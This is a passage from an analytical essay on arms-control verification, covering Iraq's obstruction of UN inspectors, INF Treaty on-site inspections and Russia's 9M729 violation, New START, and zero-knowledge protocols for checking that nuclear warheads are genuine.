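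The political scientist Gregory Koblentz proposed instead that Saddam was protecting himself. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) summarises his evidence. Throughout the 1990s the United States supported efforts to overthrow Saddam, including coup plots. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Anyone who searched a palace or questioned the Special Security Organization could learn how Saddam's guards worked and how to get past them. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. In the recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

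The sites where Iraq obstructed inspectors support Koblentz's explanation. The worst confrontations were over places whose secrets would have helped an assassin, whereas a government that wanted to spread doubt about chemical weapons could have blocked inspectors at chemical plants and ammunition depots. His explanation works less well for the early years, when Iraq had real programmes to hide, and it does not account for the false statements about biological agents. Pauly's own explanation of those statements is more convincing. He argues that Iraq admitted only what it believed its opponents already knew, because it feared that any new revelation would bring more punishment and nobody had credibly promised that full disclosure would end the sanctions.

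These explanations can all be true, since they apply to different behaviour. Fear of a coup can explain the closed palaces, and fear of punishment can explain the withheld documents. The wish to impress Iran may explain why Saddam left his neighbours and generals unsure whether he still had weapons, but it has the weakest support of the three. According to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Saddam also thought the United States must know the true state of his programmes. If so, he may have seen every demand for more proof as a pretext.

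### The transparency–security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman turn Saddam's problem into a general model in which one state may arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. In each period the states divide something worth 1, and both value the next period at δ times the current one. If δ is 0.95, all periods together are worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side detects it with probability τ. A newly armed state expects W, while a state that is caught and punished before it has armed gets V. The surplus S is what the two states together save if a deal prevents an arms race or a war.

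If the inspecting state has only its own satellites and spies, a deal can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

The left side is what a cheater risks. It loses the surplus if its programme succeeds and so becomes visible (probability λ), or if the programme has not succeeded but the other side detects it (probability τ(1 − λ)). The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of gaining W − V minus the cost of trying.

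Suppose λ is 0.1, k is 0.02 and S is 1. If the gain W − V is 5, the right side is 0.455, and τ must be at least 0.42. If the gain is 8, τ must be at least about 0.75. If the gain is above about 10.2, even certain detection would not be enough, because the cheater has a one-in-ten chance of finishing before the other side can react. Coe and Vaynman exclude this case by assuming periods so short that little arming can happen before a response. Their conclusion that a deal is always possible when monitoring carries no security risk holds only if the inspecting state can react faster than the other can break out.

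They argue that Iraq had a strong temptation to cheat and that cheating was hard to detect from outside the country. American intelligence had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and learned the extent of the biological programme only through Kamel. A deal therefore needed inspectors, who would raise τ but might also learn things that would help their governments win a war.

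This puts a ceiling on access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war would leave the inspecting state with 15 and the other with 4, destroying 1 of the total of 20. A newly armed state would get 9, so the gain from arming is again 5. The inspected state can always expel the inspectors and start arming openly, an option worth

V + λ(W − V) − k/δ = 4 + 0.5 − 0.02 ≈ 4.48.

Any deal has to give the inspected state at least that much, which leaves at most 15.52 for the inspecting state. If inspectors learn enough to make a war worth more than 15.52 to the inspecting state, that state will do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. The inspected state can foresee this, so it will not let inspectors learn that much.

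How much access is safe depends on how quickly the military advantage grows. Say that outside sensors alone detect 20 per cent of attempts, and that inspections raise this figure but also shift the expected result of a war towards the inspecting state:

| Shift in war value per 10 points of extra detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection the inspected state can allow |
|---|---|---|
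| 0.1 | 45% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 33% |

In the first row, any level of access that gives a detection rate between 45 and 72 per cent would satisfy both sides. In the second row no level would, because inspections thorough enough to reassure one state would expose the other to attack. The first requirement also rises, from 42 per cent to 45 or 60, because a state with a better prospect of winning demands more from the deal, which leaves less to reward compliance.

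The trade-off is mild when inspectors can check for the banned item without seeing much else, as in a civilian factory in a country with a free press. Iraq was close to the worst case, because the organisation that had hidden the weapons also protected the president. Coe and Vaynman suggest that neutral inspectors could ease the problem by reporting only on compliance. UNSCOM was supposed to work this way, but the CIA's use of it gave Iraq good reason to distrust the idea.

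They find similar difficulties in earlier negotiations. Between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the dockyards. The powers failed to limit armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain objected to inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then have stopped relying on British protection.

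In the model, a state may also refuse access to protect its chances in a conflict rather than to hide weapons. Coe and Vaynman prove in an online appendix that, without a deal, the arming state stays closed for this reason even though everyone already knows it is arming. A rival therefore cannot infer from a refusal of access alone that the state has weapons.

The model fits Iraq less well than they suggest. They argue that sufficiently intrusive inspections would have satisfied Washington, and point out that the Survey Group had such access after the invasion. But by then Saddam and many of his officials were in American custody, and the Survey Group still could not account for all the bombs. In the model, monitoring can miss a violation but can never raise a false alarm, and a false alarm was the error that mattered in 2003. The model also assumes that the inspecting state will reward compliance.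 If Washington intended to keep the sanctions whatever Iraq did, Iraq could expect no share of the surplus S, and no amount of access would have produced a deal.

### How missing evidence became evidence of concealment

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical weapons. They estimated the stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes but conceded that they had little specific information about it. The commission traced how they reached these figures.

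Estimates of Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile came largely from gaps in its accounts. A 1999 estimate put the stockpile at between 10 and 100 tonnes, mostly because Iraq's declarations did not match what inspectors had found. By the same estimate, Iraq could make another 200 tonnes from ingredients it had not accounted for. By 2002 the low end of the range had risen to 100 tonnes, partly because of these possible weapons. Nuclear accountants know roughly how large a gap to expect from measurement error alone, but nobody knew how large a gap to expect in Iraq's records after it had fought two wars and burned its own files.

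The claim that Iraq had restarted production rested mainly on satellite photographs of a distinctive type of tanker truck at ammunition depots. Iraq had used such trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts reasoned that the trucks were carrying chemical weapons again, that there were enough trucks to show the army had already received the weapons, and that Iraq must therefore have made more within the past year. Even if each step had an 80 per cent chance of being right when the steps before it were right, the conclusion would have a 51 per cent chance. The first step was wrong. After the war, analysts re-examined one of the most suspicious sites and concluded that the activity there had been ordinary maintenance and supply work.

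The increase in truck traffic may also have been an illusion. In March 2002, American satellites began photographing many more Iraqi sites, including depots they had seldom covered before, and analysts started to see more trucks that same month. Some analysts did not know about the expanded coverage, so they may have mistaken the additional photographs for an increase in activity.

Contrary evidence made little difference. Iraq was importing aluminium tubes that could have served in centrifuges, but their dimensions and material matched those of rocket tubes it had declared to inspectors in 1996. Most agencies dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story. Several human sources reported before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, but intelligence officers tended to regard such reports as disinformation. The commission writes that analysts had in effect shifted the burden of proof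 by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. In twelve years, the agencies did not produce one paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed its weapons.

Bayes' rule shows where the reasoning went wrong. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Iraq is hiding weapons, and that a round of inspections would find them half the time. After a round that finds nothing, the probability is

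(0.80 × 0.50) / (0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20) ≈ 0.67.

After four such rounds, if they are independent, it is 20 per cent. When a rival is skilled at concealment, a clean inspection can be almost worthless as evidence, as opponents of the 2001 biological weapons protocol feared, but it is never a sign of guilt. The clean inspections early in 2003 should have counted for more than most, and were a reason to doubt American and British intelligence, because inspectors had gone to the places that intelligence had picked out.

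Some of the evidence was also less independent than it looked. Almost all the information on mobile germ laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. His story also indirectly supported the judgement on chemical weapons, because much of the confidence in that judgement, a CIA analyst told the commission, had rested on the confidence about biological ones. The commission found no sign that political pressure had altered the analysts' conclusions, but its mandate did not cover how officials had used those conclusions.

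### Was the suspicion reasonable?

Observers had good reason to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons, hidden a nuclear programme and denied having biological weapons until a defector exposed them. Other countries' intelligence services, most inspectors and even Iraqi generals also thought it had kept something. The commission considered the original hypothesis reasonable but faulted the agencies for letting it become a presumption. It also doubted that a source in Saddam's inner circle would have settled the question.

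Defenders of the invasion add that Saddam had to supply the evidence that he was disarming. Washington Examiner's *Inspections + Verification*, for example, argues that the inspectors' job was to verify that he was actively disarming, not to search for hidden weapons unaided. Without his evidence, they could not have been certain, because he had a record of hiding things and Iraq is the size of California.

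Resolution 687 can fairly be read as requiring Iraq to prove that it had disarmed. Iraq's failure to account for its old weapons was therefore a breach whether or not any were left, and the Security Council could have kept sanctions in place on that ground. But the breach did not show that the weapons still existed. A court can rule against a company that has lost its receipts without concluding that the missing money is still in the safe. American officials went from saying that Iraq had not accounted for its weapons to saying that it still had them, with a confidence that the evidence could not support.

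By 2002, Iraq may also have been unable to meet the demand for a complete account. It could have narrowed the gaps by being more honest about its biological agents and opening its archives sooner. But it could not recreate the records it had destroyed in 1991, and neither could the Survey Group, even with the country under occupation.

Inspectors had a better chance of detecting new production than of accounting for old bombs. The resolutions provided for continued monitoring of Iraq's factories and laboratories, which Iraq had accepted in principle in 1993. David Kay, an inspector in 1991 and later the first head of the Survey Group, thought in 2004 that such monitoring would have detected a restarted nuclear programme or large-scale missile production. He told Arms Control Today (*Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*, 2004) that it would not have stopped small-scale cheating with chemical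 or biological weapons. Monitoring might still have met the significance standard, since it would have warned of the most dangerous programmes without requiring Iraq to prove what had happened to every bomb.

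## The INF Treaty: inspections that both sides accepted, and a later violation

Saddam Hussein kept inspectors out of places where they might have learned how to overthrow him. Soviet and American leaders had similar fears about their missile factories, but in December 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed a treaty that let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's factories for 13 years.

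The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It did not cover missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, mobile missiles with three warheads each that had alarmed Western Europe since the 1970s. The warheads were not destroyed; each side could remove them before destroying the missiles and, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, adapt them for weapons outside the treaty.

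### Why zero was easier to check than a hundred

At Reykjavik in October 1986, the two leaders had first agreed that each side could keep missiles with 100 warheads, none of them in Europe, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021). In July 1987 Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban instead.

A ban is easier to check than a limit because inspectors do not have to count. Suppose a treaty allows 100 mobile missiles, a state has 110, and satellites have a 10 per cent chance of seeing each one on a given day. They will see about 11, which does not show whether the state has exceeded the limit. Under a ban, seeing a single missile is enough to prove a violation, and if the state has hidden ten, the same satellites have a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one that day.

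A ban also removes many innocent explanations for missile activity. A state with 100 legal missiles needs crews, spare parts, practice launches and perhaps a factory, all of which could support another 50 illegal ones. The INF Treaty forbade making or flight-testing the banned missiles, so even one test was a breach.

Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban may still need closer monitoring than a limit of 100 weapons, because hidden weapons matter more when there are supposed to be none. This is a serious objection to abolishing all nuclear weapons, but it mattered less for the INF Treaty because each side kept thousands of other warheads that could reach the same targets.

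### How the inspections worked

Each side first declared all the missiles and launchers it had as of 1 November 1987 and where it kept them, and then had to update this information every six months. The treaty text, published by the Reagan Library (1987), allowed intermediate-range missiles only in declared areas, at declared facilities or in transit between them. No transit could last more than 25 days, and the owner had to report it within 48 hours of its end. A satellite photograph of an SS-20 anywhere else would therefore have been strong evidence of a violation.

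In July and August 1988, teams of up to ten inspectors compared these declarations with what they found at the sites. Later, inspectors could visit at short notice to check whether banned missiles had returned. A team flew to an agreed airport, such as Moscow, and only then named the site. The host then had one hour to stop moving missiles out of the site and nine hours to deliver the inspectors there. The inspectors could stay for 24 hours and check any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile.

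The inspection protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists, also protected the host's secrets. Inspectors could look inside a building or container only if it was big enough to hold a banned missile, a part of one, or its equipment. The host took any photographs they asked for, using the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print. The host could also examine the inspectors' equipment on arrival. Between visits, the equipment stayed in a store that neither side could open without the other.

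Inspectors also watched the missiles being destroyed. Crews burned or blew up the rocket stages, sawed cruise missiles in half lengthwise and cut each launcher's chassis in two. The treaty required the chassis cut to be away from any assembly joint, so that nobody could bolt the halves together again. On further visits, inspectors confirmed that the old bases had closed.

| Inspections up to June 1994 | By American teams | By Soviet and Russian teams |
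|---|---|---|
| Checking the first declarations | 117 | 34 |
| Watching destruction | 137 | 109 |
| Confirming that sites had closed | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice visits | 105 | 105 |
| Total | 459 | 275 |

The American teams made more visits because the Soviet Union had declared 130 sites and the United States only 31. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15 and finally 10, for a total of 185 over 13 years. These quotas were higher than the three or seven a year that Khrushchev and Kennedy had argued over, but the inspections could take place only at declared sites.

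Both sides had to rely on national technical means to search for undeclared sites. The treaty included the usual ban on interfering with these means or concealing activity from them, except for the shelters and camouflage used in normal training and operations. For up to three years, each side could also ask the other to display permitted long-range mobile missiles. Up to six times a year, the United States could name a base and have the Soviet Union open the roofs of its missile garages within six hours. The missiles had to stay in the open until twelve hours after the request, so that a satellite had time to pass over.

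These measures did not reveal every SS-23 missile. The Soviet Union had declared 239 of these shorter-range missiles, but in 1990 East Germany turned out to have some too. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), American sources said it would be a violation if Moscow had transferred them after reaching the agreement, and the State Department was dissatisfied with the Soviet explanation. American inspectors had visited Soviet missile bases in East Germany, but they had no right to inspect the East German army's depots.

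### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

The Soviet Union wanted to keep building the SS-25, a mobile missile with a range of 10,500 kilometres, well above the treaty's upper limit. Workers assembled it at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, where they had assembled the SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history, explains that the two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in sealed canisters of similar size and weight. American negotiators feared that SS-20s might leave the factory in SS-25 canisters.

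Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the Votkinsk plant and watched its gates day and night. They could weigh and measure any vehicle big enough to carry an SS-20 but could not enter the plant. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. At Votkinsk, an X-ray machine called CargoScan was meant to show the length and diameter of a missile's stages through its canister. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres.

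Inspectors could also pick eight missiles a year and have their canisters opened. If the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year and one was an SS-20, eight random openings would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. With 20 hidden SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be about 91 per cent. The openings alone would therefore probably miss a single illegal missile but detect cheating on a militarily useful scale.

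CargoScan was not ready until early 1990, and Soviet officials then raised objections about its operating procedures, the storage of its data tapes and X-ray safety. On 1 March they refused to let inspectors scan a railcar. The Americans watched it for more than a week before the officials announced that it was leaving. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the inspectors had its canister opened, but two more missiles left that day after only manual checks. The American secretary of state, James Baker, protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedures, and the machine was working by the end of the month.

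The Soviet refusal broke the agreed procedure, but the officials opened the canister that inspectors asked to see, so they were probably not smuggling SS-20s. It also helped that the experts could discuss specific complaints beside the machine, whereas Iraq's disputes with inspectors had rarely been so narrow.

The same problem arose at missile bases, because the Soviet Union planned to use some former SS-20 bases for SS-25s. Opening every canister there would have revealed much about the SS-25, which the Soviet Union was entitled to keep. Negotiators found a way to use the fact that an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons that pass through a canister wall, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one.

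In the summer of 1989 American inspectors measured the radiation from both types at Soviet bases, and their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became benchmarks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how later teams placed a detector outside each canister. If its reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the missile passed. Otherwise the host had to open the canister.

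If the benchmark for an SS-25 were 100 neutrons a minute, any reading from 50 to 150 would pass, while three similar warheads might give about 300. Because the difference was so large, the detector could be crude. It counted neutrons but did not record the gamma rays that can show what a warhead is made of, so inspectors learned little about the warhead's design.

The radiation test identified a missile only by its warhead load, so an SS-20 carrying one warhead might have passed. Inspectors could therefore also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the detector showed. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that the radiation test was the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons. The test did not have to prove that a warhead was genuine, which is much harder.

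According to Sandia Lab News, inspectors later used the same detectors under the START and New START treaties on long-range weapons to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use the SS-20 case to show that AI verification lacks physical measurements that trained experts can check independently.

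### Why inspectors became acceptable

The two sides had failed to agree on inspections in earlier talks, from 1980 to 1983. The United States had proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile-related sites. Coe and Vaynman found that both sides thought such inspections would reveal too much. The Soviets expected the Americans to use them to study Soviet weapons in general. American officials worried about exposing their own radar, stealth technology and industrial processes, and eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

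In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American negotiators asked for permanent access to only one factory and proposed a sensor that would recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one. They knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations from this system but judged that the system would detect enough. Coe and Vaynman conclude that agreement became possible because both governments now thought inspections posed little risk to their security.

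The other common explanation is Gorbachev's politics. He came to power in 1985, wanted to spend less on weapons and promoted greater openness. In September 1986 his government accepted foreign inspections of military exercises on Soviet soil. The next year he agreed to give up the SS-23, although his generals insisted that its range was only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit. A leader concerned mainly with protecting military advantages would have been very unlikely to make that concession.

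Egel and Vaynman (2021) write in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that earlier Soviet leaders feared that letting Westerners see inside the country would lead Soviet citizens to doubt the system's authority. According to memoirs and Politburo records that Coe and Vaynman cite, the leadership under Gorbachev decided that the generals mainly wanted to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors might embarrass the army but would not weaken it much.

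The two explanations are compatible. Gorbachev's politics explain the change in Soviet policy better than the design of the inspections does. The factory at Votkinsk held much the same kind of secrets in 1987 as in 1983, so the change depended on who was judging the danger of exposing them. But Gorbachev's politics cannot explain why the United States retreated from its own proposal, or why the treaty confined inspectors to large containers and the outside of a factory. Concern about exposing secrets explains those decisions better.

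### A missile hidden among permitted ones

The right to inspect expired on 31 May 2001. The ban had no end date, so from then on each side had to check the other with its own intelligence. The United States later concluded that Russia was developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. It raised the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014. By 2017 American officials said that Russia was deploying the missile.

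According to the United States, Russia exploited an exception in the treaty. The treaty allowed cruise missiles of any range if they were meant for ships or aircraft, and it let a state test them from a fixed launcher on land if the state used that launcher only for tests. In November 2018 the American director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could look legal on its own, but if both used the same missile, Russia had a mobile ground-launched weapon with a banned range.

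Russia denied any violation. American officials said Russia had at first denied having such a missile and acknowledged it only after the United States published the missile's name in November 2017. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty, in particular by installing missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. The United States replied that the launchers could not do so as installed.

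In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, and its NATO allies supported the charge. On 23 January 2019 the Russian military showed a 9M729 launcher and canister to foreign military attachés and journalists near Moscow. A general said the missile was a modified version of the older 9M728, about half a metre longer because it had a more powerful warhead and better guidance. He said its maximum range was 480 kilometres. The United States and several allies did not attend.

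Washington rejected the display because inspectors cannot tell how far a missile flies by looking at it on the ground. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it covers in its standard design before running out of fuel, which depends on its weight, its engine and how much fuel it holds. The extra half-metre could have held a bigger warhead, as Russia said, or more fuel. To determine the range, inspectors would have had to measure the fuel tank and learn how quickly the engine burned fuel, or see reliable data from test flights. Even that might not have satisfied Washington, which believed it had already observed flights beyond the limit and demanded that Russia verifiably destroy the missiles.

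The public had less evidence. Coats had described the pattern of tests, but the government did not publish the underlying data, which could have revealed its sources. Egel and Vaynman note that governments can share findings from treaty monitoring more easily than secret intelligence, but the INF inspections that might have produced such findings had ended nearly 18 years earlier. The charge is still probably true. The Netherlands said that its own intelligence had confirmed the missile's range, and Perkovich, who also criticises American conduct, writes in *No Losers* that Russia cheated by deploying a banned missile.

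Extending the old inspections would probably not have caught the new missile. A company in Yekaterinburg had developed it, far from the monitored gates at Votkinsk, and short-notice inspections did not cover missile factories. The inspection system was designed to prevent the return of missiles that both sides had declared in 1987, so it could miss a new one developed elsewhere. Inspectors might have been able to examine a suspicious launcher if Russia had put one at a former INF base.

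The United States therefore learned of the violation through intelligence, early enough to respond. In the six years between its first private complaint and the end of the treaty, it protested, imposed sanctions on the company and began research on a similar missile of its own, but none of this changed Russian policy. The United States announced its withdrawal in February 2019, Russia suspended its own participation the next day, and the treaty ended on 2 August. About two weeks later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile at a range the treaty had banned, using a launcher of the same family as those in Romania.

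Withdrawal was what Iklé called a restorative measure. It freed the United States to build the same weapons but took nothing away from Russia, which could now deploy the 9M729 legally. Perkovich suggests a reason the gain from cheating may have grown. If the military balance changes after a treaty is signed, a state that comes to feel disadvantaged may cheat or leave. Russian leaders had complained for years that countries such as China could build intermediate-range missiles while Russia could not. These complaints do not excuse a secret breach, but they suggest that saving the treaty might have required changing its terms.

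### New START and the sceptics

For some years after the INF Treaty collapsed, the United States and Russia still had the right to inspect each other's forces under New START, a 2010 agreement that limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The two sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. It said it would keep to the limits but stopped supplying the data that had helped the United States check this. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without an agreed limit.

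A collection from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that President Trump was right not to extend New START. It treats Russian breaches of the INF Treaty and New START as a danger to American security, and one of its papers calls "trust without verification" the wrong approach. That criticism is fair for New START's last three years, when the United States had a Russian promise but no inspections.

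Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues more broadly that American negotiators wrongly assume Russia and China also want stability, when both want to overturn an international order that favours the United States. He thinks their growing arsenals serve that aim, so he expects them to reject any meaningful limit or cheat on it. He repeats the strategist Colin Gray's saying that arms control works best when it is needed least, as it would be between the United States and Britain.

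Egel and Vaynman, writing before Trachtenberg, argue that arms control does not depend on trust. In their view, states can negotiate while expecting each other to cheat, as long as each sees some benefit in an agreement and can check whether the other keeps it. They cite the INF Treaty as an agreement negotiated at a time of tension, and note that the superpowers concluded it before Moscow had corrected earlier violations, including the Krasnoyarsk radar.

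Their last example is weaker than they suggest. The talks failed during the tension of 1983 and succeeded after Gorbachev had begun to improve relations with the West, which is closer to Gray's view. But Trachtenberg's argument goes too far. Rivals with opposed aims can still both want to avoid an expensive arms race or an accidental war. The Soviet Union had no wish to preserve American power in 1987, yet it destroyed 1,000 more missiles than the United States did and let American inspectors watch.

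The 9M729 shows the limits of the reply. Verification can replace trust in judging whether a rival is complying, but it does not give the rival enough reason to comply. Russia evidently came to value the missile more than the treaty, and the United States had no penalty that persuaded Russia to comply. If Trachtenberg is right about Russian and Chinese aims, those governments gain more from cheating than Western negotiators suppose, and a treaty would need heavier penalties as well as better inspections.

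Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks the immediate problem is that governments show little sign of wanting a deal, and until they do, the design of inspections does not matter. Leaders in Washington, Moscow and Beijing do not regard the lack of agreement as dangerous enough, and each fears that appearing eager would lead the others to demand concessions elsewhere, such as in Ukraine.

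A new treaty might also be harder to verify than the old ones. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, argues that an agreement that included China and covered smaller, highly mobile weapons would need stricter verification than New START had. INF inspectors could ignore any container too small for a missile several metres long. Inspectors looking for smaller weapons would have to open many more containers, and the hosts would have more secrets to protect.

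## Nuclear warheads: proving that an object is genuine without revealing its design

The neutron detectors used under the INF Treaty only had to tell three warheads from one. Under a treaty that required states to dismantle warheads, an inspector would have to establish that each sealed container held a real warhead. If some held fakes, the host could take credit for dismantling warheads it had kept, as Wellerstein explains in *Secrecy, verification, and purposeful ignorance* (2016).

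Opening the containers would show whether the warheads are genuine, but it would also reveal their design. Wellerstein notes that an enemy who knew exactly what a warhead contained might work out how many neutrons it would take to disable it, and that other countries could use the details to improve their own designs. Secrecy therefore matters even though the United States and Russia may have few important inventions left to hide from each other. In the 1960s American officials tried visual inspection, radiation detectors and analysis of materials in a test programme called Cloudgap. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* (2016), they found that dismantling warheads securely and verifiably was difficult and possibly unachievable.

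### Attributes, templates and information barriers

One approach is to test each object for attributes, which are properties that any warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. But agreeing on a minimum tells the host how much plutonium a fake must contain. If the minimum were 500 grams and a real warhead held 4 kilograms, the host could use the plutonium from one warhead to pass off eight containers as warheads. A minimum closer to the true mass would be harder to exploit but would reveal roughly what that mass was.

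The alternative is to compare each object with a template, a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. (Some researchers use "template" to mean a stored measurement of that warhead.) A good comparison should catch isotopic hoaxes, such as reactor-grade plutonium in place of weapons-grade, and geometric hoaxes, such as the right plutonium in rough slabs instead of a precisely made shell. But a measurement detailed enough to catch both also reveals how the warhead is built.

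Both approaches have therefore relied on an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurement, analyses it internally and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The host fears that the device might store or transmit the measurement, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green for a fake.

Satisfying both of them is hard. Philippe, Barak and Glaser write in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that people who work on such devices usually conclude that the host would supply them. The inspector could then miss a hidden switch, and could not take the device home to examine it after it had measured a real warhead. If the inspector supplied the device, it could leak secrets through the lights. It could show red for some genuine warheads in a prearranged pattern, and so convey a mass to about one part in a million with 20 results.

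Philippe, Barak and Glaser suggest that the host could test an inspector's device, destroying it if necessary, before releasing its results. Even this might not be enough. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that the chips in such devices may contain millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Other researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, which are simple enough to check.

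### A measurement with nothing to hide

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston looked for a way to avoid recording the secret at all. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographers devised in the 1980s to convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles, say 40, and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without telling him what they are. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a secret number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets. If those buckets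 held 613 marbles each, Bob now counts 653 in both. He can be fairly confident that the bags were equal, but he can't work out that each held 40 because he doesn't know that the buckets started with 613.

Their 2014 paper in the journal *Nature*, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, applies this to images made with neutrons. A beam of fast neutrons passes through an object into an array of detectors, and the parts that block more neutrons cast a darker shadow. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets, with no electronics that anyone could rig. A neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble that stays in place, so bubbles from separate exposures add up.

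The two sides first agree on a total, N_max, which is the count a detector would reach with no object in the beam. The inspector names the angles and detector positions to be used. In private, the host then exposes each detector to enough neutrons to make up the expected difference:

preload + expected count behind a real warhead = N_max.

The preloads form the negative of the warhead's image. They are as secret as the design, so the host covers the tubes. The inspector chooses at random which set of detectors goes behind which object. Both sides monitor the beam during the exposure, then count the bubbles.

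Here is an invented example with nine detectors and an N_max of 1,000. Each cell gives the hidden preload, the new bubbles and the total. A genuine warhead with a dense core gives:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 300 + 700 = 1,000 | 500 + 500 = 1,000 | 300 + 700 = 1,000 |
| Middle | 500 + 500 = 1,000 | 700 + 300 = 1,000 | 500 + 500 = 1,000 |
| Bottom | 300 + 700 = 1,000 | 500 + 500 = 1,000 | 300 + 700 = 1,000 |

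The inspector sees only the totals. They are all 1,000, as he knew they would be if the object was genuine, so they tell him nothing about the design. If the host has replaced the core with something that blocks fewer neutrons, the result is:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 300 + 700 = 1,000 | 500 + 500 = 1,000 | 300 + 700 = 1,000 |
| Middle | 500 + 500 = 1,000 | 700 + 450 = 1,150 | 500 + 500 = 1,000 |
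| Bottom | 300 + 700 = 1,000 | 500 + 500 = 1,000 | 300 + 700 = 1,000 |

The extra 150 bubbles expose the substitution and reveal something about how the fake differs from the real warhead. Because the protocol protects the host's secrets only if the host is honest, the host has another reason not to cheat.

### Why the inspector chooses at random

A dishonest host could prepare a special set of detectors for the fake, with a preload of 550 in the centre, since 550 + 450 is also 1,000. But the inspector also measures the template, and the host doesn't know which set will go behind which object. If the inspector puts the special set behind the template, the central detector there shows 550 + 300 = 850, while the one behind the fake shows 1,150. With one template and one fake, the host is caught half the time. Over five rounds, each with new detectors and random choices, the chance of being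 caught rises to 97 per cent.

*Designing Protocols* mistakenly describes one successful round as giving a 50 per cent probability that the objects are identical. The 50 per cent is the chance that a round exposes a fake if there is one. An official who put the chance of a fake at 20 per cent beforehand should still put it at about 11 per cent after one successful round.

Testing many objects together makes cheating harder without extra rounds. With 25 objects and a template, the host prepares 26 sets of detectors. A single fake escapes detection only if the set prepared to hide it happens to be placed behind it, so the chance of catching it is 25 in 26, or 96 per cent.

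Fakes are hardest to catch when there is only one or when every object except the template is fake. With ten objects including the template, a cheater who uses one fake or nine has a one-in-ten chance that all the detectors end up in the right places. With five fakes the chance is 1 in 252, because the two kinds of detectors can be distributed in 252 ways.

A mismatched object may also pass because the measurement is imprecise. If this happens with probability β, a host with n objects escapes with a probability of at most

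1/n + β(1 − 1/n).

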